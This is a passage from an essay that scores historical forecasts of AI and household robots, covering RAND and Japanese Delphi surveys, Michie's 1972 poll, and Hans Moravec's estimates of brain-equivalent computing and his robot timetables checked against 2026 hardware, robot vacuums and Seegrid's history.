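The panel was probably overconfident as well. Gordon and Helmer asked several panels for the year by which they were 90% sure an event would happen, as well as the year by which they thought it 50% likely. For events that the panels expected by 2000, the 90% date was typically 1.8 times as far away as the 50% date. If that ratio held for robot services, the panel's 90% date for them was between 1992 and 2012. This estimate is rough because the ratio is an average over many events, but no plausible ratio would move the date as late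 as 2026.

The study also includes short descriptions of the world in 1984, 2000 and 2100. The description of 2000 mentions "many menial robot services", but household robots and fully automated highways appear in the description of 2100. The study presents that description only as a picture of what thoughtful people found conceivable. It is therefore easy to misquote, since a reader could cite it for household robots by 1990 or by 2100. The panel's median is the better forecast to score, because the panel was answering a definite question.

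Three years later, Helmer made forecasts of his own in *Prospects of Technological Progress* (1967), a paper for a conference in Tokyo. He thought it very probable that by 2000 highly intelligent machines would be effective collaborators of scientists and engineers, and he gave fully automated highway transport a lower but still good chance. AI systems now collaborate with scientists, but they became good at it only in the mid-2020s, so the first forecast was about 25 years too early. The second has not come true and is at least 26 years too early. Helmer was also virtually certain that people would live "surrounded by numerous automata", but his examples were data banks, teaching machines and other devices that handle information, and his list has no household robots.

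### Asking people who worked on AI

Most of RAND's respondents in 1964 could not have had much experience with robots, because hardly anyone did. By the early 1970s there were enough artificial intelligence researchers to survey them directly.

In *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (1973), Firschein, Fischler and colleagues surveyed experts using the Delphi method. Two of the four researchers worked at Lockheed's research laboratory in Palo Alto, and at least one, Stephen Coles, worked at the Stanford Research Institute, where Shakey was built. Coles also published a personal forecast in 1975. The team first listed products that might come out of the research. They then asked experts when each product would exist as a prototype, when it would be sold commercially, and whether its uses were possible and desirable.

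Asking for two dates was an improvement on RAND's questions because it separated a laboratory demonstration from a product on sale. The gap between the two dates is also a forecast of how long it would take to get from one to the other.

In 1972, Donald Michie, of the Freddy project, polled 67 British and American computer scientists on how long it would take to build a computing system with the intelligence of an adult human. They chose from a few fixed periods, and the median answer was 50 years, or 2022.

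The forecast by Michie's respondents has held up far better than Simon's or the ones in *Life*. Their predicted date of 2022 was off by a few years at most if intelligence means intellectual work done at a keyboard, but it is already at least four years too early if intelligence includes physical skills such as walking into an unfamiliar kitchen and making breakfast.

The poll's good result deserves only limited weight because the choices included 20 years, 50 years and more than 50, but nothing between 20 and 50. A respondent who expected 35 years had to round up or down. Still, the poll is evidence that the field as a whole was more cautious than the people journalists liked to quote. It also weakens the idea that all experts of the time expected humanlike machines within a couple of decades.

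Other surveys from the period did worse. In *Should we trust the oracle?*, Kreling asked the contributors to a 1969 Delphi forecast to review their predictions. The predictions were too optimistic, and many contributors had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project.

### Counting hits without checking dates

People who look back at old surveys often check whether a predicted development has happened but ignore when the experts expected it. This makes the surveys seem much more accurate than they were.

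Gordon's own review of the 1964 survey lists automated language translation among the forecasts that were "on target", and fusion power and a manned landing on Mars among the big misses. However, the automation panel expected translators with correct grammar by 1979 at the latest. Software that could usually manage this in ordinary text arrived in the second half of the 2010s, more than 35 years late, which is about as large as the error for the IQ machine. By Gordon's standard, the forecast of robots as household slaves would count as a success whenever they arrived, even in 2060.

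RAND has used the same generous standard. In *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, a short look back at the survey, Bauman (2020) counts translators among the predictions that came true and adds that robotics has eliminated some jobs. Both statements are correct, but a planner can't use them to judge how far to trust the next panel's dates. Bauman does consider dates for population, where the experts erred in the other direction. They expected 8 billion people by 2100, but the world already had 7.8 billion in 2020.

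The problem matters most for Japan, which has surveyed experts on future technology about every five years since 1971. Assessors later judged that about 70% of the topics in the first five surveys had been at least partly realized, but they did not compare the predicted years with the actual ones.

The 70% figure therefore does not measure how well the experts predicted dates. If a panel expected ten inventions by 1985 and seven of them arrived in 2000, an assessor in 2005 would find 70% realized, although every date was wrong by at least 15 years. The share also tends to rise the longer the assessor waits, which favours the oldest surveys.

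The label "partly realized" is also a serious problem when judging forecasts about household robots. A robot vacuum partly realizes almost any forecast of a machine that cleans the home, even if the forecast was about a general-purpose robot. Finally, survey organizers choose the topics, and a list full of modest improvements to existing products will score higher than a list of robot servants, however skilful the experts are.

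Loose wording can also make a forecast hard to prove wrong. In *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, Muehlhauser (2016) examined the 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, one of the best-known works of professional forecasting. Kahn and Wiener listed a hundred innovations they considered very likely by 2000, including extensive use of robots under human control and housekeeping that was automated or at least more mechanized. Factories used many robots by 2000, so the first forecast was right if factory use was enough, but wrong if Kahn and Wiener meant robots in daily life. The second was almost certain to come true, because even an improved dishwasher would make housekeeping more mechanized.

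### Housework in the early 2030s

A survey published in 2023 avoids some of these problems. In it, 65 AI experts from Britain and Japan considered 17 kinds of housework and care. For each one, they estimated what share of the time people now spend on it could be automated within five and ten years. The average estimate for ten years was 39%.

Estimates for separate tasks are more informative than a single date for a household robot. The experts gave their highest ten-year estimate, 59%, to grocery shopping and their lowest, 21%, to physical care of children. But much of the time saved on grocery shopping could come from ordering online, without a robot in the house. The 39% estimate is therefore a forecast about automation in general, and it could come true without a general-purpose household robot.

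The Japanese men in the survey gave notably lower estimates than the other experts. The researchers connected this with the unequal division of housework between men and women in Japan. Whatever the cause, a survey with more Japanese men would have produced a lower average for the same technology. The makeup of the panel may also have affected RAND's results, since more than half of its respondents worked for or advised one institute.

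The forecast period, counted from publication, ends in 2033, so the forecast cannot be scored yet. Scoring it will be difficult even then, because the experts estimated how much work machines could take over, and families may still choose to cook and look after children themselves. A study of how people spend their time would therefore miss some of the work machines could do. A fairer test would measure how much of each of the 17 tasks a machine on sale in 2033 can do in an ordinary home without a person controlling it.

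## Moravec's estimate of the computing power a humanlike robot needs

Hans Moravec published the calculations behind his forecast, whereas people who answer a survey can give a date without explaining it. He estimated how fast a computer must be to do what a human brain does, and then when a computer that fast would be cheap. Both steps are simple arithmetic, so a reader can check them and compare most of the figures with the computers of 2026.

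### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, began with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understood it unusually well, and programmers had written robot-vision software that did a similar job. About a million nerve fibres lead from the retina to the brain. Each carries a signal about one small patch of the image, and the signal indicates an edge or a movement there. The calculation has three steps:

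1. Robot-vision programs need about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. A million detections therefore take 100 million instructions.
2. The retina processes about ten images a second, which makes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying 1,000 MIPS by 100,000 gives 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions a second.

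Moravec's estimate allows 1,000 instructions a second for each of the brain's roughly 100 billion neurons. He accepted that this was probably too little to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 precisely timed pulses a second. He had in mind the easier task of writing an efficient program that gets the same results as a group of about a thousand neurons without copying each one.

Moravec estimated memory separately, supposing that each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, stores about one byte. That comes to 100 million megabytes, or 100 terabytes. This is one megabyte for each MIPS of his processing estimate, which was roughly the ratio in computers from the 1940s to the 1990s. A machine with that ratio can run through its whole memory in about a second. Moravec took the agreement as support for both figures, but the support is slight because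 one byte per synapse was a round guess.

His other check was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. Ordinary chess programs used about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue's chess performance was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the estimate for a brain. The two figures are consistent if Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Moravec thought this plausible, but a third or a three-hundredth would be just as plausible, and nobody had measured the fraction, so the check can only catch a very large error.

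### When the hardware would cost $1,000

The largest supercomputers of 1998 could do a few million MIPS, and Moravec expected their successors to be fast enough for a human mind within a decade. He did not expect anyone to use them for that, because they cost tens of millions of dollars and were needed for scientific calculations that nothing else could do, while people were plentiful and much cheaper. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only when their computers cost about $1,000.

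He had also seen that supercomputers had done little for his own field. According to *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998), artificial intelligence researchers used computers that cost $10 million in the mid-1960s, $1 million in the 1970s and $100,000 in the early 1980s, then $10,000 workstations by the end of that decade. The price of computing power fell about as fast as budgets, so a typical research program had about 1 MIPS throughout. The power available to each researcher started to rise only in the 1990s, when budgets could hardly shrink further.

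To predict when a $1,000 machine would be powerful enough, Moravec extended a chart of computer costs since 1900. The computing power available at a given price had doubled every two years from the 1950s to the 1970s, every 18 months in the 1980s, and every year by the late 1990s. Personal computers had just passed 100 MIPS in 1997 and needed to become a million times faster, which takes about 20 doublings. They would reach that speed in 2017 if power doubled every year, in 2027 if it doubled every 18 months, and in 2037 if it doubled every two years. Moravec forecast the 2020s, which did not require yearly doubling to continue.

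Engineers were warning at the time that chips would soon stop improving. Moravec replied that they had given similar warnings in the mid-1970s, and that research laboratories had produced solutions as soon as the industry needed them.

### Three estimates in twenty-five years

This was his third estimate. In a short history of his own forecasts, Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, gave these figures:

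| Estimate made | Operations a second | Machine | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A million linked microprocessors, for a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| Late 1970s | 1 trillion | A supercomputer, with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories | About 2000 |
| 1988, *Mind Children* | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1998–99, *Robot* | 100 trillion | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

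Moravec reached the first figure by comparing the number of switching operations in the brain with the number in computer circuits. His colleagues each had 1 MIPS of computing power and considered a requirement a million times higher "horribly pessimistic". For *Mind Children* he started from the retina instead and scaled up by the number of neurons. For *Robot* he scaled up by volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina, and this raised the result tenfold. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) compared the *Mind Children* estimate to ten thousand Cray 2 supercomputers, then among the fastest in the world.

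Moravec's forecast date slipped by about 46 years. The hundredfold increase in his estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain explains only 7 to 14 of those years, because it takes about seven doublings at the rates he used. The rest came from waiting for a powerful enough home computer instead of assuming a government would provide a few billion dollars.

The sources differ slightly on the 1988 forecast. Moravec's history gives a $10,000 computer, but a sentence that readers have quoted from *Mind Children* predicts that a supercomputer costing $10 million will reach 10 trillion operations a second before 2010, and that a personal computer costing $1,000 will do so by 2030. The book is the better evidence. In the preface to *Robot*, put online as *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (1998), Moravec projects humanlike competence in $1,000 computers in forty years, or about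 2038. That is later than the date for the hardware, and it may allow time to write the software.

### The disagreement with John McCarthy

McCarthy, the head of Moravec's laboratory at Stanford, thought that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked ideas. Moravec disagreed because of his work on vision. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) argued that the laboratory's computer, a PDP-10, was about a million times too slow. He calculated that human vision applies 10,000 simple operations a second to a million-point image, while the PDP-10 took 160 seconds to apply one. This made the PDP-10 1.6 million times slower, but he cut the factor to about 100,000 because a program can skip parts of the picture. A second method, based on how many neurons can change state in a second, gave a factor of about a million for the whole nervous system. He expected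 the missing computing power to be available for a million dollars within ten years.

McCarthy (1976), in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, replied that a well-programmed computer of the day could reach human-level intelligence and perhaps human-level vision. He doubted that the ideas of the time would be enough even with a billion times more power, though he conceded that the shortest path might well include Moravec's millionfold increase. As a test, he proposed that if speed were the only obstacle, Moravec should have been able to show human-level vision working very slowly. By Moravec's own figures, the PDP-10 could fully process one picture in 160,000 seconds, or just under two days, and a newer model could do it in nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time.

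A slow computer can run any program that fits in its memory, but it slows the experiments people need to do to write that program. Moravec (1978), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, described trying to improve the vision program that steered the Stanford Cart. Each picture took several minutes to process, and a change in the program often showed its effect only after tens of pictures, so one experiment lasted hours. An idea that needed 100 times more computing would have taken weeks to try once. A PDP-10 could have run the right program if someone already knew it, but people were unlikely to discover that program by experimenting on such a slow machine.

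Moravec (2000) granted in *Ripples and Puddles* that the idea that existing hardware was powerful enough could seem plausible for reasoning, but he called it "preposterous" for sensing, since eyes and ears take in megabytes of data every second.

Each was partly right, because computer vision needed both faster computers and better programs. Nobody has come close to human-level vision on a 1-MIPS computer, and the systems that now recognize everyday objects were trained on vastly faster ones. But computers have become far more than a billion times as powerful since 1976, and the vision programs of that year would still perform poorly on today's machines.

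### The forecast and the hardware of 2026

Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card for gamers released in January 2025, is a suitable machine for testing the 1998 forecast. American consumer prices have roughly doubled since 1998, so Moravec's $1,000 is worth about $2,000 today.

| | Moravec's requirement | RTX 5090 | Card as a share of requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 100 trillion instructions a second | 105 trillion operations a second | 105% |
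| Memory | 100 terabytes | 32 gigabytes | About 0.03% |
| Price | $1,000 in 1998, about $2,000 now | $1,999 at launch | About 100% |

The price covers only the card. The rest of the computer adds perhaps $1,000, and shops have often charged more than the launch price. These differences amount to about one doubling, which is small for a forecast made 27 years ahead.

The speeds are harder to compare because an instruction is not the same as an operation. Nvidia counts multiplications and additions of 32-bit numbers at the highest rate the card can reach. Moravec's MIPS came from tests that mixed arithmetic with fetching data and other everyday work. The count also depends on precision. The forum essay *Structural estimates of human computation* gives 1,300 trillion operations a second for an older card, the RTX 4090, but that rate is for 8-bit numbers and assumes the card can skip half the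 work. The same card reaches about 83 trillion with 32-bit numbers.

A graphics card is fast only when it can do the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. Finding edges in an image is that kind of work, so the comparison is fair for the retina, but it overstates the card's speed for a program that must keep choosing between different steps. An ordinary desktop processor with 16 cores, each running at 5 billion cycles a second and completing about four instructions per cycle, does 320,000 MIPS, which is about 300 times slower than Moravec's estimate requires. At that speed, ordinary processors have doubled in speed only every two and a half years since 1997.

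Moravec was therefore right about the speed partly because of specialized chips, which he had not counted on. Dan Clemmensen, an engineer who commented on the 1998 paper, objected that the cheap machine need not be a general-purpose computer. Moravec agreed that special hardware, such as graphics chips, sometimes helped, but thought the advantage might be "fleeting". The advantage has lasted, and most modern AI runs on chips of this type.

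The memory forecast is much further from being met. The card has only about 1/3,000 of the 100 terabytes needed, and adding 64 gigabytes of ordinary memory brings the computer to only about 1/1,000. Five large disks would hold that much, but each takes most of a day to read from end to end, and Moravec's ratio requires a one-second read. Even if memory doubled every year until the end of 2029, it would grow only eightfold.

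The shortfall may matter less than Moravec expected. A language model with a trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, fits in one or two terabytes, so much intellectual work can be done with far less than 100 terabytes. Nobody knows yet how much memory a household robot needs.

| Forecast | Made | Due | Outcome by December 2026 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million buys a million times the power of a PDP-10 | 1976 | 1986 | 2004 at the latest | Up to 18 years, too early |
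| 10 trillion operations a second for $10 million | 1988 | Before 2010 | 2004 at the latest | None |
| 10 trillion operations a second for $1,000 | 1988 | 2030 | 2017, with a graphics card | 13 years, too late |
| 100 million MIPS for $1,000 | 1998 | The 2020s | 2025, with a graphics card | None |
| 100 million megabytes in the same machine | 1998 | The 2020s | About 1,000 times short | No score yet |

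The 2004 machine was a cluster of 1,100 Macintosh computers at Virginia Tech. Moravec reported that it cost about $6 million and exceeded 10 trillion operations a second, or no more than $600,000 per trillion. The 2017 card was Nvidia's GTX 1080 Ti, priced at $699. The table omits the 1974 estimate because it depended on a crash programme that nobody funded.

These forecasts were very accurate about computer speed. The only one that was much too optimistic was from 1976, when Moravec expected prices to fall a thousandfold in ten years, ten times more than the trend on his chart.

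### Is the retina a fair sample of the brain?

100 million MIPS may be the wrong target, even if the forecast of when computers will reach it is accurate. Moravec's multiplier for scaling from the retina to the whole brain is questionable because he took the retina to be less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, while anatomists put its area at about 11 square centimetres. With that area, the brain is less than 10,000 times as large as the retina, and the estimate falls by a factor of ten or more.

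*Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* collection that opens with Hanson (1998), includes several other objections with Moravec's replies. Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, pointed out that the retina is flat, highly optimized and very regular, while the brain's outer layer is a dense three-dimensional network that may compute much more. He preferred to scale by the number of neurons, and concluded that Moravec's estimate might be 10 to 100 times too small. His own numbers actually imply a lower estimate than Moravec's, because they make the brain only 1,000 to 10,000 times the retina. But his other method, counting the signals that pass between groups of neurons, gave 100 times Moravec's figure.

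Moravec defended using volume to scale his estimate from the retina to the whole brain by arguing that evolution can build one large neuron as easily as two small ones, using the same energy and material. He admitted that the retina was untypical, and could not say whether this made his estimate too high or too low. The retina has to be thin and transparent, which may have forced it to compute more per cubic millimetre than the rest of the brain, or prevented it from doing so.

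In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister* (2019), Meister, who studies the retina at the California Institute of Technology, was sympathetic to scaling up from the retina to get an upper limit on the computing power needed to simulate the brain. He saw nothing particularly simple about the retina, which probably has a hundred types of cell. He expected human-level AI to need less computing power than that limit, since synapses are noisy and the brain uses huge numbers of neurons to represent a single quantity reliably.

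Another commentator, Paul Hughes, suggested that structures inside each neuron also compute, which would raise the requirement at least a hundredfold. Moravec replied that his method starts from what a piece of tissue accomplishes, so it already includes whatever happens inside the cells. This is a strong reply for the retina, provided that the retina mostly detects edges and movement. It does not help if neurons elsewhere make more use of their internal structures.

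The most thorough later study is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith, an analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. He gave more weight to estimating the computing power needed to model the signals between neurons than to scaling up from the retina. The neuron method suggested between a tenth of Moravec's figure and a thousand times as much. He thought it more likely than not that ten times Moravec's figure would be enough, and less than 10% likely that the brain's abilities require more than ten million times that figure.

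AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists estimates by Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom that are 10,000 to 100 billion times Moravec's. These estimates are for emulating a particular brain in detail, which isn't necessary for a robot that washes dishes.

Even large errors in the estimate change the date relatively little. Computing power doubled about every 17 months between the 100 MIPS of 1997 and the RTX 5090, and at that pace a tenfold increase takes under five years. Across the range Carlsmith found plausible, the $1,000 machine (in 1998 dollars) would arrive between about 2020 and 2039. The objections about software are more serious because they put no limit on the delay.

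### Hardware without the software

Robin Hanson, then a health policy scholar at Berkeley, suggested that if computing power really set the pace of progress, funders should dismiss most researchers and give the remaining few supercomputers. Moravec replied that concentrating all the equipment in 1% of the laboratories would gain only about seven years, and that the political fallout would probably cost the field 90% of its funding.

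He then built a small model in which a thousand researchers, using ordinary computers whose power doubles every year, reach human-level AI in year 20. If funders dismiss seven-eighths of the researchers and spend the savings on hardware, the date moves to year 17, and with only ten researchers left it moves to year 14. But Moravec did not believe that ten people could get through enough trial and error in 14 years. In saying so, he conceded much of Hanson's point, since progress would then depend on the number of people and experiments as well as on computer speed. Hanson answered that the model needed a formula for how researchers and computers combine to produce discoveries, because without one the best plan might be to stop all research and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap.

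Hanson's other, harder question was why faster computers should solve problems that seemed limited by how much a program knows. Moravec's examples of progress that had followed computer speed were chess, vision, speech and handwriting. Many researchers had avoided these fields because they thought speed limited them, and had chosen problems they thought were limited by knowledge instead. Moravec agreed that intelligence needed terabytes of accumulated knowledge, and that other bottlenecks would appear once there was enough computing power. He hoped that a commercial robot industry would collect the data, and maintained that computing power was the main constraint for the time being.

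Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the risks of AI, made a more general criticism in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), using an invented dialogue with Moravec. He argued that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Only the first follows a steady trend. The brain's computing power does not determine how much an artificial mind would require, because engineers might need far less if they understood intelligence well, and far more if they did not.

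The dialogue in Yudkowsky's essay has Moravec predicting human-level AI for about 2010, when supercomputers were due to reach 10 trillion operations a second. Readers disputed this in the comments. The AI researcher Paul Christiano called it uncharitable and quoted the sentence in which Moravec gave two dates, 2010 for a supercomputer and 2030 for a personal computer. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also works on AI forecasts, found that *Mind Children* predicted human-equivalent power in a personal computer in 40 years, and machines that surpass people in every important way within 50. The readers have the better case, because Moravec explained in 1998 why nobody would use a supercomputer to imitate one person, and the preface to *Robot* also describes the 1988 forecast as one about personal computers forty years ahead. The fair dates for judging *Mind Children* are therefore about 2028 and 2038,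 and neither has passed.

Correcting the date does not answer the argument about the three factors. Carl Shulman, another commentator, partly answered it by arguing that hardware probably explains more of the progress, since computing power has grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few. Vanessa Kosoy objected that some old programs, such as the simple chatbots of the 1960s, would never match new ones, no matter how fast the computer.

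Chess gives some support to both. Christiano reported tests suggesting that a modern chess program could have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning to far less than a thousandth. But at the level of play reached by 2015, software mattered more, because the old programs gained too little from extra speed. The result also weakens Moravec's check against Deep Blue, since the computing power needed to play like Kasparov depends heavily on the program.

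Learning requires additional computation. Carlsmith notes that one image-recognition program needed about a billion times as much computation to train as to classify a single picture. Moravec had partly anticipated this, expecting factories to train robot software on computers perhaps 1,000 times faster than the robot's own and then copy the result into every machine. If the robot's computer classified ten pictures a second, a billion classifications would take it about three years, but would take the factory's computer little more than a day. Companies now train AI on huge machines and copy the result, although they spend far more on those machines than Moravec thought anyone would.

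Data for robots is a tighter limit than computing power. Language models could learn from text that people had already written, but there was no comparable collection of recordings of hands doing housework. In Figure's home tests, the robots succeeded far less often when trained without the company's data on human behaviour.

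## Moravec's timetable for robots, checked against what was built

Moravec expected household robots to need only a tiny fraction of a brain's computing power for simple chores. He thought they would then improve in steps, roughly as animals had. Between 1991 and 2008 he published dates for most of these steps, and many of those dates have passed.

### Four generations of universal robot

Moravec expected four generations of the universal robot, a mass-produced mobile robot that has arms and runs different programs for different chores. He compared each generation with an animal. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000) gave one set of computer speeds for the four generations, *Robots, After All* (Moravec, 2003) gave another, and Scientific American published a third in 2008.

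| Generation | MIPS (2000) | MIPS (2003) | MIPS (2008) | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | Runs a program for almost any simple chore |
| Mouse | 100,000 | 300,000 | 100,000 | Learns from successes and mistakes |
| Monkey | 5 million | 10 million | 5 million | Rehearses a job in simulation |
| Human | 100 million | 300 million | 100 million | Reasons abstractly about what it perceives |

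In his 1991 essay *The Universal Robot*, Moravec used a robot that cooks beef Stroganoff to explain the differences. The lizard-level robot follows fixed steps. If it bangs its elbow on a cabinet while chopping the beef, the owner has to find it another place to work or ask the software company for a fix.

The mouse-level robot has several weighted alternatives for each step, such as chopping with the left hand or the right. A collision lowers the weights of its recent choices and a job done efficiently raises them, so a robot that keeps hitting things with one hand gradually learns to use the other. The monkey-level robot practises and makes its mistakes in a simulation of the kitchen before it touches the beef. The simulation also includes people, so the robot could explain that there are candles on the table because its owner likes candlelit dinners. The human-level robot adds a reasoning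 program that draws general conclusions from this model of the world.

Moravec based the pace of his timetable partly on the falling price of computing and partly on evolution. The first animals with nervous systems appeared about 550 million years ago, and brains like a guppy's took another 200 million years to evolve. He estimated that robots had made the same progress in about 20 years, ten million times faster. At that rate, robots would need 35 years, from 2003 to 2038, to match the remaining 350 million years of evolution.

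This assumes that what took evolution a long time will also take engineers a long time. Moravec believed rational thought was perhaps less than 100,000 years old so, taken literally, engineers should need less than four days to add it.

### How the dates moved

*Scientific American* published Moravec's article in December 1999 and an updated version in 2008. Between the two, he gave a talk, *Robots*, and in 2003 wrote *Robots, After All* and an encyclopedia entry on robotics.

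| | 1991 essay | 1999 article | Talk of about 2000, abstract | Same talk, slides | 2003 articles | 2008 article |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-emptying vacuum that maps the home | – | – | About 2005, features not specified | 2010 | By 2013 | No date |
| Utility robot for several tasks | – | – | After the vacuum | 2015 | – | – |
| Universal robot, lizard level | 2000–2010 | 2010 | After 2010 | 2020 | 2020 | 2010 |
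| Mouse level | 2010–2020 | – | Later decades | 2030, for "larger mammals" | 2030 or 2033 | – |
| Monkey level | 2020–2030 | – | Later decades | – | 2040 or 2043 | – |
| Human level | 2030–2040 | 2040 | By mid-century | – | Before 2050, or by 2053 | 2040 |

The talk's dates are inconsistent. In the subtitle, Moravec promised mass utility robots "this Decade", but in the slides he put a robot with arms that could do several tasks at 2015. The slides also date the vacuum five years later than the abstract does. Their date for the universal robot matches the one in both 2003 articles, so he may have revised the slides but not the abstract.

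The 2008 article again forecasts the universal robot for 2010, even though Moravec had given 2020 five years earlier. The sentence is nearly the same as in 1999, except that the robot's computing power is now 20,000 MIPS instead of 5,000. Someone probably updated the computer speeds and left the old date. Moravec first made the forecast eleven years ahead, so it was less reckless than the 2008 version suggests. But it was just as wrong, and the 2008 article still appeared under his name.

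Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed for a lizard-level robot rose twentyfold, from 1,000 MIPS in 1991 to 20,000 in 2008, yet in both texts he predicted that the robot would arrive by 2010. Computers improved fast enough to meet the higher estimate, but the robot did not appear.

### The forecasts that have come due

| Claim | Made | Due | Outcome by December 2026 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
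| Small automatic home vacuums | About 2000 | 2005 | Roomba in 2002; mapping and self-emptying in 2011 | 3 years, too late, or 6 years, too early |
| A vacuum that maps, recharges and empties itself | About 2000 | 2010 | Samsung, 2011 | 1 year, too early |
| The same kind of vacuum at a consumer price | 2003 | By 2013 | Samsung, 2011 | None |
| Large industrial markets for robots with 3D vision | About 2000 | 2005 | Moravec's own company had sold a dozen by late 2007 | Too early, but "large" is too vague for a figure |
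| A utility robot with arms that does several tasks | About 2000 | 2015 | Not on sale as an autonomous home robot | At least 11 years, too early |
| Universal robot | 1991, 1999 and 2008 | 2010 | Not yet | At least 16 years, too early |
| Universal robot | About 2000 and 2003 | 2020 | Not yet | At least 6 years, too early |
| Universal robot that learns | 1991 | 2020 | Not yet | At least 6 years, too early |

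The robot vacuum was Moravec's best forecast. *Dustbot* (Moravec, 1998) had described a machine with cameras on every side, a docking station that collected its dust and an optional arm for plugging itself into wall sockets. In the slides, the vacuum still had the map and the docking station, and it would also work unattended for months.

By 2003 companies had both parts of the idea, self-emptying and mapping, but in different machines. The Associated Press article *Robot vacuum works all night* reviewed the RC3000, a $1,499 vacuum from the German company Kärcher. The RC3000 emptied its dust into the charging station and set out again without prompting, but it had no map, turned at random when it hit something, and took six hours to clean an 800-square-foot apartment. The same year, Samsung presented a vacuum that drew a 3D map of its surroundings, according to *Samsung Unveils High-tech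 Robot Vacuum Cleaner*.

The first product to combine mapping with self-emptying was apparently the NaviBot S, launched in September 2011. According to Samsung's *Navibot S* (2011), it mapped the home with a camera, emptied itself into a two-litre bin and resumed cleaning where it had stopped. By May 2012 it had reached Australia, where Fenech (2012) described it for buyers in *Samsung's new Navibot S robot vacuum cleaner*.

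Samsung said only that the robot could run for several days without help, so the forecast of months without help took longer to meet. iRobot (2018) announced a $949 Roomba with a base that held 30 binfuls of dirt. The company advertised weeks without attention, and one binful a day would fill the base in a month. Colin Angle, its chief executive, said that this robot delivered the vision iRobot had started with almost 20 years before. If the forecast is judged on months without help, its error is therefore at least eight years instead of one.

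Whether the forecast of a utility robot for 2015 came true depends less on how it is interpreted. If factory work counts, humanoids that can run different programs became available in the mid-2020s, about ten years late. For homes, the closest equivalents are robots still on pre-order or steered by a person. The universal robot is further off. Moravec's 1991 examples of its tasks included cleaning bathrooms, cooking gourmet meals from fresh ingredients, tuning up a particular model of car and hooking patterned rugs, all done by one machine with different software and, if necessary, extra tools.

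### Seegrid and the six-month rule

Moravec also expected the market to grow in stages. Robots that could find their own way would sell first to factories and warehouses. The income and experience would help develop a home vacuum, with perhaps a hundred million potential customers. Vacuums would lead to cleaning robots with arms, then to utility robots and finally to universal ones, with each success attracting investment for the next. He co-founded Seegrid based on the first stage, so its history is a partial test of the rest of his theory.

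The main obstacle was reliability, which is why Moravec required six months of trouble-free work. Customers had sent back machines that ran perfectly for a month and then wedged themselves in a corner, got lost, rolled over an employee's foot or fell down stairs. If a machine had worked well for six months before failing, customers forgave the failure as they would an employee's sick day.

Robots on prepared routes could meet this standard because engineers fixed their failures one by one, starting with the most common, until the machines ran for years. The best robots that charted their own routes could run for only days in an office corridor. If "days" means three, they needed to become about sixty times more reliable to meet the standard.

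Moravec's answer was to give robots a better map. His laboratory divided space into a grid of cells and combined many unreliable measurements to estimate whether each cell was empty or occupied. A three-dimensional grid holds about a thousand times as much information as a flat one, so two places are less likely to look alike. It also lets the robot detect obstacles above or below the height of a flat scan.

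Moravec founded Seegrid in Pittsburgh with Scott Friedman in February 2003. That October he expected the company's first product, a light self-navigating cart, in about a year. By late 2007 Seegrid had sold its first dozen robots, which pulled loads through warehouses and factories, so sales probably began up to three years later than planned.

A worker taught the robot a route by walking it through once. According to *Scientific American*, the robot took images about once a second through four pairs of cameras, picked out a few thousand distinctive patches and compared their positions with a stored map of a 30-metre "tunnel" around the route. The method was similar to the Stanford Cart's but much faster. It met Moravec's demand that customers be able to change a route without a specialist, though the robot did not find its own routes.

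Seegrid struggled commercially in its first decade. A chapter in Global Restructuring Review's *The Art of the Pre-Pack* (2019) reports that by 2014 Seegrid had raised about $61.4 million and owed about $45 million, with 41 full-time staff and too little revenue to cover its costs. It filed for bankruptcy protection that October. Court papers quoted in *Seegrid files for Chapter 11 protection* (Tobe, 2014) described the company as "virtually, if not totally, out of cash".

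A dispute between Seegrid's two largest investors had blocked other ways of refinancing the company, which weakens its bankruptcy as evidence against Moravec's theory. But the theory depended on industrial robots paying for the move into homes, and after eleven years they could not cover their own costs. By then Seegrid was selling navigation kits to forklift makers. In the talk of about 2000, Moravec had expected a similar product, a camera-covered "navigation head" for existing vehicles, within three years.

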